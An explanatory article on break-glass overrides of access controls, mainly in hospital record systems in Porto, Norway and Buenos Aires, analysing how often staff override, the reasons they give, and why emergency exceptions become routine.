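# Break-glass overrides: how emergency exceptions to access controls become routine, and how to audit them

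## What is a break-glass override, and why do systems have one?

A break-glass override is a built-in way to immediately skip one of a computer system's normal controls, such as a rule, block or approval step, on the condition that the system records the use and someone can check it later. The name comes from fire alarms and extinguishers kept behind glass. Anyone can break the glass to reach them, and the broken pane shows that somebody did. Hospitals build overrides into their electronic patient records, and companies that run large computer services build them into their server management tools. Overrides are now also an issue for AI agents, which run commands and change files. Many of their riskier actions have to pass a check first, and somebody has to decide who may skip it.

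### One override, step by step

Hospital S. João in Porto, the second-largest hospital in Portugal, switched on an override of this kind in May 2009. A Portuguese law of 2005 limits who may see genetic information, and the hospital had a group of 11 doctors who could open reports containing it. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes what happens when a doctor outside that group clicks on such a report. The software checks the login and password, looks up the doctor's profile and refuses access. A window then warns the doctor that they lack authorization and that going ahead has consequences, but it also has a button to continue. The doctor has to give a justification, either from a list or typed under "Other". The report then opens immediately, without anyone else's approval.

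The software also adds a row to an audit table, even when the doctor backs out, recording the time of the warning, the session, the report, the doctor's choice and the reason. Once a week it emails a summary to the doctor's superior, who can demand a better explanation or start disciplinary action. This review is the after-the-fact audit, in which somebody other than the user checks the overrides. HL7's *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, part of an international standard for record systems, requires a similar log entry for every successful override. The entry must include the organization, the system, the network address, the time, the event, the rationale and, "if known", the user.

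In the first 15 weeks, doctors outside the group tried to open genetic reports 385 times. They went ahead 208 times and turned back 177 times, usually by answering "no" and sometimes by closing the browser. Farinha and colleagues conclude that the warning acts as a filter, which seems right for the abandoned attempts. They also compare these weeks with the same weeks of 2008, when there was no warning, and find that accesses fell from 21% to 14% of the genetic reports on file. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of reports had tripled. The 14% also includes the attempts that doctors abandoned. Based on the published percentages, doctors outside the group opened genetic reports about 190 times in the 2008 period, compared with 208 times in 2009. Some of the 2009 attempts may also be repeats, since new users could mistake the warning for a software error and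 click again.

### Why the normal rules are never complete

Access control is the part of a system that determines who may do what to which data. Managing permissions person by person quickly becomes impractical, so most large organizations assign permissions to roles, and people get the permissions of their role. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes a typical set of rules at S. João hospital. Doctors can see information on all patients except the most sensitive items, such as HIV or cancer results. Certain doctors, appointed case by case, can see those as well. Nurses can read the records of patients registered in their own department. Researchers get temporary access, administrative staff get none, and a few IT staff can access everything.

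Rules like these follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their tasks need, so that a mistake or a bad actor can do only limited damage. The principle assumes that whoever writes the rules knows in advance what each person's tasks will need, and in a hospital nobody knows that. A nurse from one department may help out in another, or a patient may arrive unconscious while the doctor who normally treats them is asleep. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) point out in *How to securely break into RBAC* that a system built purely on roles can only grant or deny a request. Such a system denies access in cases that nobody foresaw.

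Security design tends to overlook the harm done when a system wrongly denies access. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes too little access as in effect a denial of service (the term for an attack that makes a system unusable) against people trying to do their jobs. Too much access makes breaches more likely. Adding rules can't close the gap between the access people need and the access the rules allow, because that gap consists of situations the rule-writers did not think of.

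The Porto team noticed that, before electronic records, a hospital professional who needed a file but lacked permission would walk into the records room and read whatever was there. The only safeguard was that a colleague might see it and find it odd. An electronic override gives up very little protection compared with that, and it adds a record of the access. The team said it wanted to combine "maximum freedom" of access with "maximum responsibility" for anyone who takes an exceptional action.

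### Inline overrides, emergency accounts and standing bypasses

People use "break-glass" for several quite different arrangements. S. João built an inline override. When the system refuses a doctor access to a report, it offers an override that covers only that report and leaves one log entry with one justification.

An emergency account is a separate, highly privileged login that an organization keeps for when the normal login or approval fails. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee of medical equipment trade associations, uses "break-glass" to mean this kind of account. It focuses on operators of medical devices or information systems who cannot log in because authentication has failed while a patient is waiting. Operations teams keep similar accounts for their servers. Anyone logged in to an emergency account can use all of its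 privileges until they log out, and if several people know the password, the log may show that the account was used but not who used it.

A standing bypass is a setting that turns a control off until someone turns it back on. One example is disabling automatic logoff, which ends a hospital workstation session after some minutes without activity and annoys people who walk back and forth between a patient and a screen. Petronella Tech's *HIPAA Access Control 45 CFR 164.312(a)* lists automatic logoff disabled "because providers complain" among common failings at medical practices. The firm sells compliance services, so this illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it happens. Disabling the control takes one decision and leaves perhaps one log entry. After that, every abandoned session stays open and nothing marks it as an exception, so an auditor has almost nothing to check.

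### Overuse and misuse

Overuse and misuse of an override call for opposite responses. Overuse is using it for permitted work when there is no emergency, and misuse is using it for a purpose that is not permitted at all.

*Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces* (Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2008) gives two examples that show the difference between overuse and misuse. In the first, a hospital employee who cleans surgical instruments looks up each patient's disease, because different infections need different cleaning protocols. No rule gives cleaners access to diagnoses, so the employee overrides every time. This is overuse, because the work is legitimate and the fault lies in the rules. In the second, an employee looks up the disease and then also reads the patient's personal data with malicious intent, which is misuse. The two may look the same on the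 screen, down to the justification.

Ardagna and colleagues propose sorting requests into four groups. The system grants common practice as usual. It always refuses certain requests, called hard stops, which no override can pass. It allows foreseeable exceptions under their own conditions. For example, a nurse may read the records of another nurse's patient in an emergency, but only while on duty, after filling in a privacy form, and with notice to the data's owner. The system grants and logs everything else. Supervisors then read the log and reclassify requests. The cleaner's lookups become a foreseeable exception, so they no longer appear as emergencies, and the snooping becomes a hard stop. Ardagna and colleagues expect the number of overrides to shrink as supervisors do this. They offer a design and a worked example but no hospital trial, and the scheme depends on supervisors actually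 reading the log.

It is also not always clear what counts as an emergency. *Emergency access*, US federal guidance on certifying record software, includes life-threatening situations but also "normal patient care where timely access to electronic health information becomes critical", so a doctor who needs a record quickly during routine care may qualify. Calling an override overuse therefore requires a judgment about urgency, usually by someone who wasn't present. Hospital logs contain many overrides that would need this judgment.

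### Allow it now, settle it later

The theory is older than the Porto system. Dean Povey, a security researcher in Brisbane, named it "optimistic security" in a 1999 workshop paper, and the same year built a working version for Unix computers. Povey (1999), *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of a user with a deadline who comes in early and finds that a proposal won't print because someone has changed the printer configuration. The administrator is not there to fix it. Ordinary users normally shouldn't edit the configuration file, but in this case it would be better if the user did.

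Povey sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules explicitly forbid; and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need privileges the user does not normally have. Ordinary access control is pessimistic and blocks both dangerous and questionable actions. An optimistic system blocks only the dangerous ones and lets questionable ones through but records them. An administrator decides afterwards whether to accept them, undo them, or punish the user and withdraw the privilege.

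For the undoing to work, Povey requires that every questionable action have a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. The system must identify the user, run only actions that can be reversed this way, and record everything needed to reverse them in a log that the user cannot alter. Povey's prototype, tudo, does this for files. Before a program changes a file, tudo copies it to a protected area, and when the session ends it stores the difference between the two versions so that an administrator can restore the old one. Povey states that the approach assumes users mostly behave, questionable actions are rare, and the administrator can repair the damage.

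The first problem with optimistic security is that it can undo wrongful changes to data but not wrongful reads. No compensating action can make a person forget a secret they have read. An override like the one in Porto is a read, so hospitals can't undo its misuse and can only deter it with the threat of being found out.

Deletion is nearly as bad, because an administrator can reverse it only if the system made a copy beforehand. Povey advises against having tudo copy deleted files, since a large clean-up would fill the disk, so recovery depends on ordinary backups. Messages already sent over a network pose a similar problem, which Povey leaves to future work. Povey says financial systems should keep pessimistic access controls because the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

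An override that looks reversible may have effects that tudo can't undo. Suppose a user loosens the permissions on the system's password file. Tudo can restore them, but while the file was open, anyone could have used the opening outside tudo's view, so the administrator "can never be sure what the user did". One override, with one log entry, has created a standing bypass, and the user can always say it was an accident.

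Break-glass also assumes that overrides will be rare, because a person has to judge each questionable action. That assumption may not hold. In 2006, before their system went live, Ferreira and colleagues asked what would happen if managers received so many notifications that they stopped checking them.

### What US law requires

Hospitals in the United States must have some form of emergency access to electronic health information. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, says organizations must establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency", and marks this as "Required" (45 CFR 164.312, *Technical safeguards*, as in force in July 2026). A separate standard in the same provision requires audit controls, which are mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in the systems that hold the data.

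The HIPAA regulation does not specify how emergency access should work, and it does not mention warning windows. Many hospitals attach break-glass warnings to particular records, such as those of their own employees, and some believe that HIPAA requires this. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organization, calls this a myth in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* (an EHR is an electronic health record). HIPAA requires reasonable steps to limit access to those who need it, but the AMA finds no specific duty there to put break-glass warnings on all employees' charts. It recommends the warning only for employees who ask for it, because warnings on other employees' charts add clicks for the clinicians treating them. The AMA has an interest here because it represents doctors, who have to do the extra clicking, but its reading fits the text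 of the regulation.

In the AMA's case, break-glass also serves the opposite purpose. For the equipment makers, it lets in someone who would otherwise be locked out, while on an employee's chart it slows down someone who could otherwise have opened the record directly. The mechanism is the same, and how often people encounter it depends on how many records the hospital puts behind it.

The Security Rule may change, though not soon. In January 2025 the government proposed a revision that would, among other changes, require a compliance audit at least every 12 months and make every specification mandatory, according to a law firm's summary reprinted by Mondaq. Emergency access is already mandatory. Automatic logoff would become mandatory too; it is now "addressable", which gives organizations some room to justify an alternative. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications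 now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now classes the revision as a "long-term action", after an earlier target of May 2026. Paula Stannard, the official in charge, has said her office has not decided which of the proposals, if any, to finalize, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*.

### What happens when the override is hard to reach

A randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals came close to testing whether a system could drop the override and make people follow the rules, though it involved prescriptions rather than access to records. Brian Strom and colleagues published the trial in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking them together makes serious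 bleeding much more likely, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination even though pharmacists phoned to warn them.

Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. The control group continued to get phone calls from the pharmacist. For the other group, the ordering software blocked the second drug with a "nearly hard stop", which Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organization, describes as a block that can be overridden only through a deliberately inconvenient procedure. A clinician could either phone the pharmacy or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second option for only seven alerts during the trial.

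The block was very effective at changing behavior. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the blocked arm, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the control arm where an alert would have fired. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower in the blocked arm. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the arms still differed at the end.

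The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because of four patients in the blocked arm. One got the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive measure when they should have. Two got their warfarin late, by one day and by three. The researchers found no infection or clot in the records that the delays could have caused, but the board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial. The board had initially questioned whether the trial was ethical because it thought the alert would so obviously help that the control group would lose out.

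Four patients are not many, and the trial does not show that the block did more harm than good. That would require counting the bleeds it prevented, which Strom and Schinnar say would take a further review of records. The trial also did not test a pure hard stop, since clinicians could still override the block by phone. If anything, this makes the delays more significant, because some patients waited days for a drug they needed even though an override existed and the alert said where to find it. By the time of the 2010 announcement, the hospitals were relying on the pharmacist's call, and by Strom's count about 300 patients a year were still getting both drugs, some for good reason.

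## How often do hospital staff override, and for what reasons?

At the hospitals with published logs, staff override every day and mostly give ordinary work as the reason. The best counts come from Norway, Argentina and Portugal. In the Norwegian and Argentine hospitals, about one in six or seven record accesses used an override. In Porto, the warning covered only genetic reports, so overrides were a tiny part of the system's traffic, but staff needed one for five out of six openings of those reports.

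None of these prompts was reserved for emergencies, so the counts show how often people went outside the rules to do their work, not how often they falsely claimed an emergency.

### Central Norway: half of all patients in a month

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access control in Norwegian patient records, describes two overrides in hospital systems. The one for real emergencies typically made the user give a reason and retype their password, opened only part of the record at a time, and expired after a while. Under Norway's code of conduct for health information security, hospitals are to follow up every use of this override as a deviation.

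The other override, called "actualization", covered access that was lawful and normal from the user's point of view but that the rules had not provided for, such as when a patient had moved between departments. The user picked a reason from a list and continued.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. It found the use of these exceptions "too frequent and widespread" to count as exceptional. According to Hystad, who draws on Rostad's later doctoral work, the logs covered one month at eight hospitals in Central Norway. Actualization accounted for 17% of all record accesses, and staff used the emergency override 67 times.

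The fuller totals for the 2006 study are second-hand, and the accounts disagree. One later summary reports over 295,000 uses of actualization in the month, involving the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients, with 43% of 12,258 users invoking it. Hystad reports 54,096 uses, but that is about 54% of 99,352, so it is almost certainly the number of patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021) reports that 12,298 staff members, about 45% of users, used the override, which looks like a mix-up between everyone who used the system and those who overrode. All three accounts make the rough scale clear, but the exact figures are unreliable.

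If the larger totals are right, each person who used actualization did so about 56 times in the month on average, or roughly twice a day, which would make it a normal step in opening a record.

Staff used the override meant for emergencies only 67 times. Even if those uses involved 67 different patients, staff accessed the records of about 800 patients through actualization for each one they accessed through the emergency override. Some real emergencies probably went through actualization too, because it required less of the user, but the logs don't distinguish them from other cases.

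Overrides were also common in Norway outside the central region. Hystad cites an internal project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where actualization accounted for about 15% of all the documents staff opened.

### Buenos Aires: a prompt on a system that had been open

At Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires, a 750-bed teaching hospital, any member of staff with a valid login could originally open any patient's record, whatever their job. In July 2013 the hospital added rules about who could do so without giving a reason. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) describes the rules and analyzes the first year of logs.

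The rules were meant to identify who was treating whom. A family doctor could open a patient's record directly, and so could any doctor who had seen the patient in the last 180 days or had a visit scheduled. For patients on a ward, doctors in the admitting department, doctors with a referral, the ward's nurses, and pharmacists had direct access. Emergency department and home care staff did too.

Everyone else saw a pop-up window asking why they wanted the record. The choices included "patient under my care", "medical auditor", "health informatics" and "other justification", which opened a text box. The software did not check the answer, so any user could pick any option and continue.

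From July 2013 to June 2014 the system logged 20,540,708 accesses. The rules covered 85% of them, and the other 15%, about 3.1 million, needed a justification. That is more than 8,000 justifications a day at a hospital network with 7,500 staff.

Alassia and colleagues treat the 85% as a good result, and it probably is for a first attempt at writing rules. But the total is so large that the remaining 15% is still far more than any group of people could read. The study also doesn't report how many users turned back after seeing the prompt, so it can't show whether the prompt stopped anyone.

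### Porto: did the warning turn people away?

Of the three, only Porto has a count of people who gave up at the warning. In its first 15 weeks, the warning at Porto's S. João hospital seemed to deter people from overriding. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) follows the same log until the end of 2012, and the effect looks weaker over that longer period.

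Over those 44 months, unauthorized staff tried to open genetic reports 5,608 times. They went ahead 3,071 times (55%) and abandoned the other 2,537 attempts. Authorized staff, who never saw the warning, opened reports 567 times. In the 18 months before the warning was introduced, unauthorized staff opened reports 842 times and authorized staff 159 times.

Ferreira and colleagues say that the hospital prevented 45% of unauthorized accesses. If so, openings by unauthorized staff should have grown much more slowly than openings by authorized staff. Dividing the counts by the number of months gives a rough test:

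| Per month | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports opened by authorized staff | 8.8 | 12.9 | +46% |
| Reports opened by unauthorized staff | 46.8 | 69.8 | +49% |
| Attempts abandoned by unauthorized staff | none possible | 57.7 | |

Openings by authorized and unauthorized staff grew by almost the same percentage, although only unauthorized staff had to get past a warning. Unauthorized staff made 84% of all openings both before and after the warning.

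The most natural comparison in the data shows no sign that the warning filtered access, but this doesn't prove that it had no effect. The authorized group was small, some of its members may have left, and the need for genetic reports may have grown faster elsewhere in the hospital.

Users may have returned to complete many of the 2,537 attempts they abandoned. In 93% of the abandoned attempts the user closed the browser, and users pressed the button marked "I don't want to see this report" only 171 times in 44 months. In the first 15 weeks, most doctors who turned back had answered "no", but later almost none did.

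Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether users mistook the override window for an error and restarted the browser, or thought that closing it would leave no trace. They also suggest that people may try several times before accepting that they have to click through. One of the heaviest users overrode 131 times and abandoned 128 attempts, which is about what one would expect from someone who closes the window once, then tries again and clicks through. The hospital could check its log for how often the same person opened the same report a few minutes after abandoning an attempt, but the published analysis does not include that count.

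Some of the paper's other figures don't match its own table. The text gives 144 attempts a month after the warning, "71 from unauthorised users". According to the table, unauthorized staff made about 127 attempts a month and all staff made about 140. The figure of 71 is roughly the monthly number of successful overrides. The text also gives an increase of almost 200% in attempts, but the table supports about 150%.

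Even the corrected increase is weak evidence about how people behaved, because there were far more reports to open. The number of genetic reports rose 170%, from 2,875 before the warning to 7,774 afterwards. Attempts to open them grew by a slightly smaller percentage.

Authorized staff accounted for 16% of the reports opened in both periods. Ferreira and colleagues report a fall from 16% to 9% because they include abandoned attempts in the total. The fall also worries them, and they suggest checking whether the group's members are still the right people, which may still be sensible.

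### The three counts side by side

The studies use different denominators, so their percentages are easy to misread.

| | Central Norway | Buenos Aires | Porto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | July 2013 to June 2014 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
| What led to an override | A patient outside the user's normal access | No link to the patient that the rules recognized | A genetic report and a user outside the group |
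| Overrides per day | Nearly 10,000 (second-hand figure) | About 8,400 | About 2 |
| Share of accesses | 17% of record accesses | 15% of record accesses | 84% of openings of genetic reports |

Staff at S. João in Porto viewed about 1,525 reports of all kinds a day, and roughly one view in 700 involved an override. A manager could read the resulting two or so justifications a day without much trouble. However, staff opened the reports that the law singles out for protection mainly by override, and the authorized group was a minority of those reports' readers.

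A low number of overrides can therefore hide a rule that staff override almost every time it applies. Judging whether a control works requires the override rate for that control, because a count for the whole system will usually look reassuring.

### What people say when asked for a reason

Users in Porto chose the reason "I have urgency to see this report" for only 40% of overrides (1,229). For 27% (834), they chose the other fixed reason, that they belonged or should belong to the authorized group. For the remaining 33% (1,008), they wrote their own reason.

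In 525 of the written reasons, just over half, users said that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. The system had blocked these doctors from seeing the results of genetic tests they had ordered. Other reasons also described recognizable medical work, with 116 mentioning studies of thrombophilia, a tendency to form blood clots, and 56 mentioning pregnancy or infertility.

It is unclear whether this counts as overuse. A strict reader of the Portuguese law could say that the treating doctor had no right to see the report at all. The hospital evidently disagreed, since it did not block such access completely.

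The three people who overrode most often accounted for 394 overrides, about 13% of the total, and gave the same answer nearly every time.

- User A overrode 137 times and chose urgency 134 times.
- User B overrode 131 times and claimed to belong to the authorized group every time.
- User C overrode 126 times and wrote 124 times that they had asked for the patient's exam.

Any of these could be true. User A may work somewhere that needs genetic results quickly. But User B's case should have been settled years earlier. Somebody needed either to add B to the group or, if B didn't belong in it, to object to the false statement. Apparently neither happened, because B gave the same reason 67 times in 2009 and 2010 and another 64 times in the next two years. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether anyone was following up the justifications and, if so, who.

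Repeating the same reason also makes it less useful to a reviewer. Even when the reason is honest, it does not describe the particular patient, and it would be the same if A, B or C had looked up a neighbor.

Written reasons fell by almost 60% in 2012 compared with each of the previous two years. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that users may have moved to the fixed reasons, found the reports in another application or on paper, or stopped opening reports they didn't need. The published figures don't show which of these happened. This matters because if people were reading the same reports on paper, the override log was missing some of the access it was meant to capture.

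### Half a million entries of nonsense

Free-text justifications worked worse in Buenos Aires, where users wrote about 1.06 million of them in the year. Alassia and colleagues sorted them by content and classed 52%, or roughly 550,000, as nonsensical text or acronyms with no clear meaning. Some of the acronyms surely meant something to the people who typed them, so 52% is an upper limit on pure nonsense, but an auditor can't use either kind.

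In the readable half, nutrition staff accounted for 203,693 entries, referrals for 131,946 and billing for 124,681, which together make up 43% of everything that users wrote. The rules had left out whole categories of people with a regular reason to open records, like the instrument cleaner in Ardagna and colleagues' example, and those people had to enter a reason hundreds of times a day. Rostad and Edsberg had found the same split in Norway, where most of the recorded reasons were too uninformative to support a search for misuse, but the informative ones showed where the rules needed changing.

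Over the year, users in Buenos Aires used the text box less and chose "patient under my care" more, which let them through in two clicks. Alassia and colleagues suspect that people had adapted to the window and were taking the shortest route past it. They compare this to alert fatigue, where people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

As an alternative explanation, they suggest that new residents may have used the text box more because they didn't yet know the options. Residents start at the hospital every June or July, so the first half of the study had more newcomers. The hospital did not change the system during the year, so new menu options could not have drawn people away from the text box.

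A second year of data would help decide between the two explanations. If new residents caused the pattern, use of the text box should jump again the following July. If staff in general had learned the quick option, most of the drop should last. With only one year of data, both explanations remain plausible, and both could be true.

The reason "patient under my care" became less trustworthy as more staff gave it. An honest doctor would give that reason, but it was also the quickest answer for everyone else, and the log can't be used to tell them apart.

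The Norwegian lists had a similar weakness. In the Rikshospitalet project, about a third of the staff who used actualization most frequently said they did not consciously choose among the reasons. In interviews with 17 heavy users, about half found the step irritating and about half said one gets used to it. In the log, a reason selected without thinking looks the same as one considered carefully.

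### Changing the rules afterwards

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should depend on the process of care as well as the department where someone works.

Norway's national standard for patient records required "decision-based access" from 2001, but hospitals took more than a decade to introduce it. This means that whoever has to carry out a decision about a patient's care can open that patient's record. Hystad repeats an example from the standard in which a surgeon registers a decision that a patient should return for a check a year after an operation. That decision lets a different doctor open the record to do the check, without an override.

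DIPS, the largest supplier of record systems to Norwegian hospitals, built this in three layers. First, the system automatically checks its records for a reason to grant access, such as a patient admitted to the user's unit, a planned appointment, a referral waiting for assessment or a place on the operating list. If it finds none, the user can get "green light" access by picking a purpose from a list that includes research, teaching, quality control and an inquiry from the patient. "Blue light" access is for emergencies and requires a written reason. Green light access is essentially actualization under a new name, but users need it less often.

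Sørlandet hospital trust, in southern Norway, introduced decision-based access in 2012. According to the project's final report, the settings departed from the trust's own principles. The software couldn't be fitted to every group's way of working, and staff complained that so many exceptions were cumbersome. The trust responded by giving staff wider normal access than it had planned.

A hospital's override rate can fall because its access rules have improved or because it has given more staff regular access. In the second case, patients may have less privacy than before, and the log will contain less evidence of it, because accesses that used to be recorded with a justification now look like all the others.

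Hystad surveyed panels of users and system administrators and took reports from the record database at the users' hospital trust. He concluded that extensive use of exceptions was still necessary to keep patients safe, and that nobody was systematically following up the long logs that resulted. Central Norway, where the original problem came to light, was still running its old system in 2014 but was in the process of replacing it.

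The Buenos Aires hospital planned instead to tighten access. Normally, only a family doctor or a registered member of the care team would get in. Others would use a "blue light button" in emergencies, which would trigger an automatic email as part of an audit. The hospital would also extend the rules to cover the uses it had found in the free text, and give each department its own list of reasons. It makes sense to cover those uses before tightening access, because otherwise nutrition and billing staff would have turned to the emergency button, and the hospital would have had just as many overrides, now labelled as emergencies.

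### Newer logs, mostly from prescribing

Newer counts of record-access overrides are hard to find. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) examined break-glass use at the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital, for signs of misuse, and *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* also deals with detection. Most hospital log studies since 2020 cover the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be dangerous. Those warnings concern a medical decision rather than a person's right to see a record, so their override rates don't apply to record access. The studies can still show how people respond to a prompt for a reason.

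*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers about 4.2 million overridden warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Users gave no reason for 38% of them. For another 43%, they chose "physician approved override", which mostly restates that someone overrode the warning. The problem with the Buenos Aires text box also occurred here. Users typed a reason in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or a repeated letter.

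*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) examined 102,887 emergency department warnings, of which doctors overrode 64%. Overrides were least common for the sickest patients. Doctors overrode 57% of warnings for patients in the most severe category and 69% for those in the least severe, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If time pressure in emergencies were the main cause of overrides, the pattern should be the reverse. Residents overrode more often than senior faculty, 64% against 56%.

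Differences in the drugs patients need may explain part of this, and some of those overrides will have been correct. But it goes against the idea that people override because of emergencies. Staff also override automated medicine cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, reports that many studies found unnecessarily frequent overrides, including for drugs that nobody needed urgently.

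### How many overrides were misuse?

None of the three record-access studies can show which overrides were misuse, because none established what the user was doing with that patient on that day. The Buenos Aires researchers worked with de-identified data and could not have checked. The Porto researchers could see that three people overrode far more than anyone else, but not whether those people were careless, malicious or missing from the authorized group. Rostad and Edsberg judged a search for misuse infeasible because the log was too large and the recorded reasons were of poor quality.

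Overrides are easier to judge in prescribing than in record access, because a reviewer can compare an overridden drug warning with the patient's condition and decide whether the doctor was right to ignore it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) set out to review studies of this kind systematically. For record access, the evidence is usually in a rota, a phone call or a conversation in a corridor, and often nobody wrote it down.

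Surveys suggest that some hospital staff misuse their access to records, but they don't measure how much of this misuse involves overrides. Hystad cites a 2008 survey by Andresen and Aasland of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, 17.6% of whom admitted having read patient information at least once out of curiosity or for some other reason they did not consider professionally or ethically respectable. A later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital found 13.6%. These figures are shares of people over an unspecified period and include snooping through normal access, so they can't be converted into a percentage of overrides. The true figures are probably higher, because some people would rather not admit to snooping.

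The opposite error, in which staff stay out of records they should have read, is just as hard to count. The 2,537 abandoned attempts that Ferreira and colleagues reported could include a doctor who opened the wrong report by mistake and left, a curious colleague who decided not to look, and a doctor who needed the result but was put off by a warning about consequences. The log records all three in the same way, and nobody checked what happened to the patients.

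Two surveys give some reason to take the last case seriously. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% said they had at least once not read information they should have, because the system would trace the access to them. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they professionally should have. Those answers concern logging in general, which is much less intrusive than a window that interrupts a doctor with a notice of possible consequences.

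## Why does an emergency exception become routine?

There are four main explanations. The access rules may leave out part of the job, so staff need the override for ordinary work. Staff may stop noticing a warning they see every day, which is called habituation. Overriding may save the user time now, while any harm comes later, rarely, and to someone else. Staff may also override the controls because their colleagues do and nothing bad happens to them.

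These explanations predict different patterns in a log:

| Explanation | What the log should show |
|---|---|
| Gaps in the rules | Overrides cluster in certain jobs and tasks, the reasons describe real work, and numbers drop once someone repairs the rule |
| Habituation | Each user's reasons get worse with exposure, and attention partly returns after a break or a change to the window |
| Costs fall on others | Users take the quickest route and override less after someone warns them |
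| Colleagues' example | Rates differ between teams doing similar work, and newcomers drift toward their team's rate |

The hospital logs best support the explanation that the rules have gaps. The best evidence for habituation comes from experiments outside hospitals. The logs provide little evidence for testing the other two explanations.

### Rules that leave out part of the job

The readable reasons from Buenos Aires and Porto mostly described recognizable work, such as billing or a doctor checking a test they had ordered. Hystad obtained a more detailed breakdown from the record database of the Sørlandet trust in Norway. It covers August and September 2013, about ten months after the trust introduced decision-based access. In those two months staff used an exception 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day.

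| Reason chosen | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Inquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All others | 4,323 | 13% |

Much of this is office work. Over the two months, secretaries averaged about 20 uses each and staff with the title "konsulent", usually an administrative post, averaged 43, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. Going by those averages, secretaries and konsulents accounted for about half of all uses. Someone answering an insurer's letter may have no current link to the patient that the software can detect, so they need the exception every time.

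Hystad's panel of users also blamed the rules, ranking missing automatic access rules as the biggest problem with access control and reasons missing from the list as the second, although they agreed only weakly on the order. Rostad had earlier recommended adding six reasons to the older system in Central Norway. The Sørlandet software included equivalents of four of them, but users still wanted more.

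The panel's third-ranked problem was that users can pick the wrong reason, which limits the table's reliability. The reason they pick most often is also one of the vaguest. Still, secretaries override more than twice as often as senior doctors, which is hard to explain if the work itself plays no part.

The remaining prediction, that overrides drop once someone fixes the rule, is untested. The Norwegian, Argentine and Portuguese studies don't provide a clean count of overrides before and after the fix.

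Hospitals might try to avoid these gaps by letting the people who do the work write the rules. In *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT*, Wang, Smith and Gettinger tested something close to this with 164 staff at a teaching hospital. They randomly assigned the staff to two groups and gave both the same 13 scenarios. One group judged each scenario as an abstract rule about what a certain role may do. The other group imagined being in the situation and needing to act. Everyone answered on a five-point scale from restrictive to open.

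People who imagined being in the situation wanted looser access than people setting rules in seven scenarios, and tighter access in two, both of which involved access by non-medical staff. The other four showed no clear difference. The scenarios were hypothetical, and more vivid wording may have influenced the answers in other ways. But both groups came from the same hospital staff, so knowing the work didn't prevent the gap. People who write a rule in a meeting may find it too strict when treating a patient.

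### Warnings that people stop seeing

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to observe people becoming habituated to repeated computer security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

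In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined, with a partial recovery between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about what each app could access. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance changed.

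The field experiment is the most relevant to hospitals because it measured what people did as well as where they looked. But its participants were installing apps, and clinicians treating patients may have better reasons to read a warning or to dismiss it quickly.

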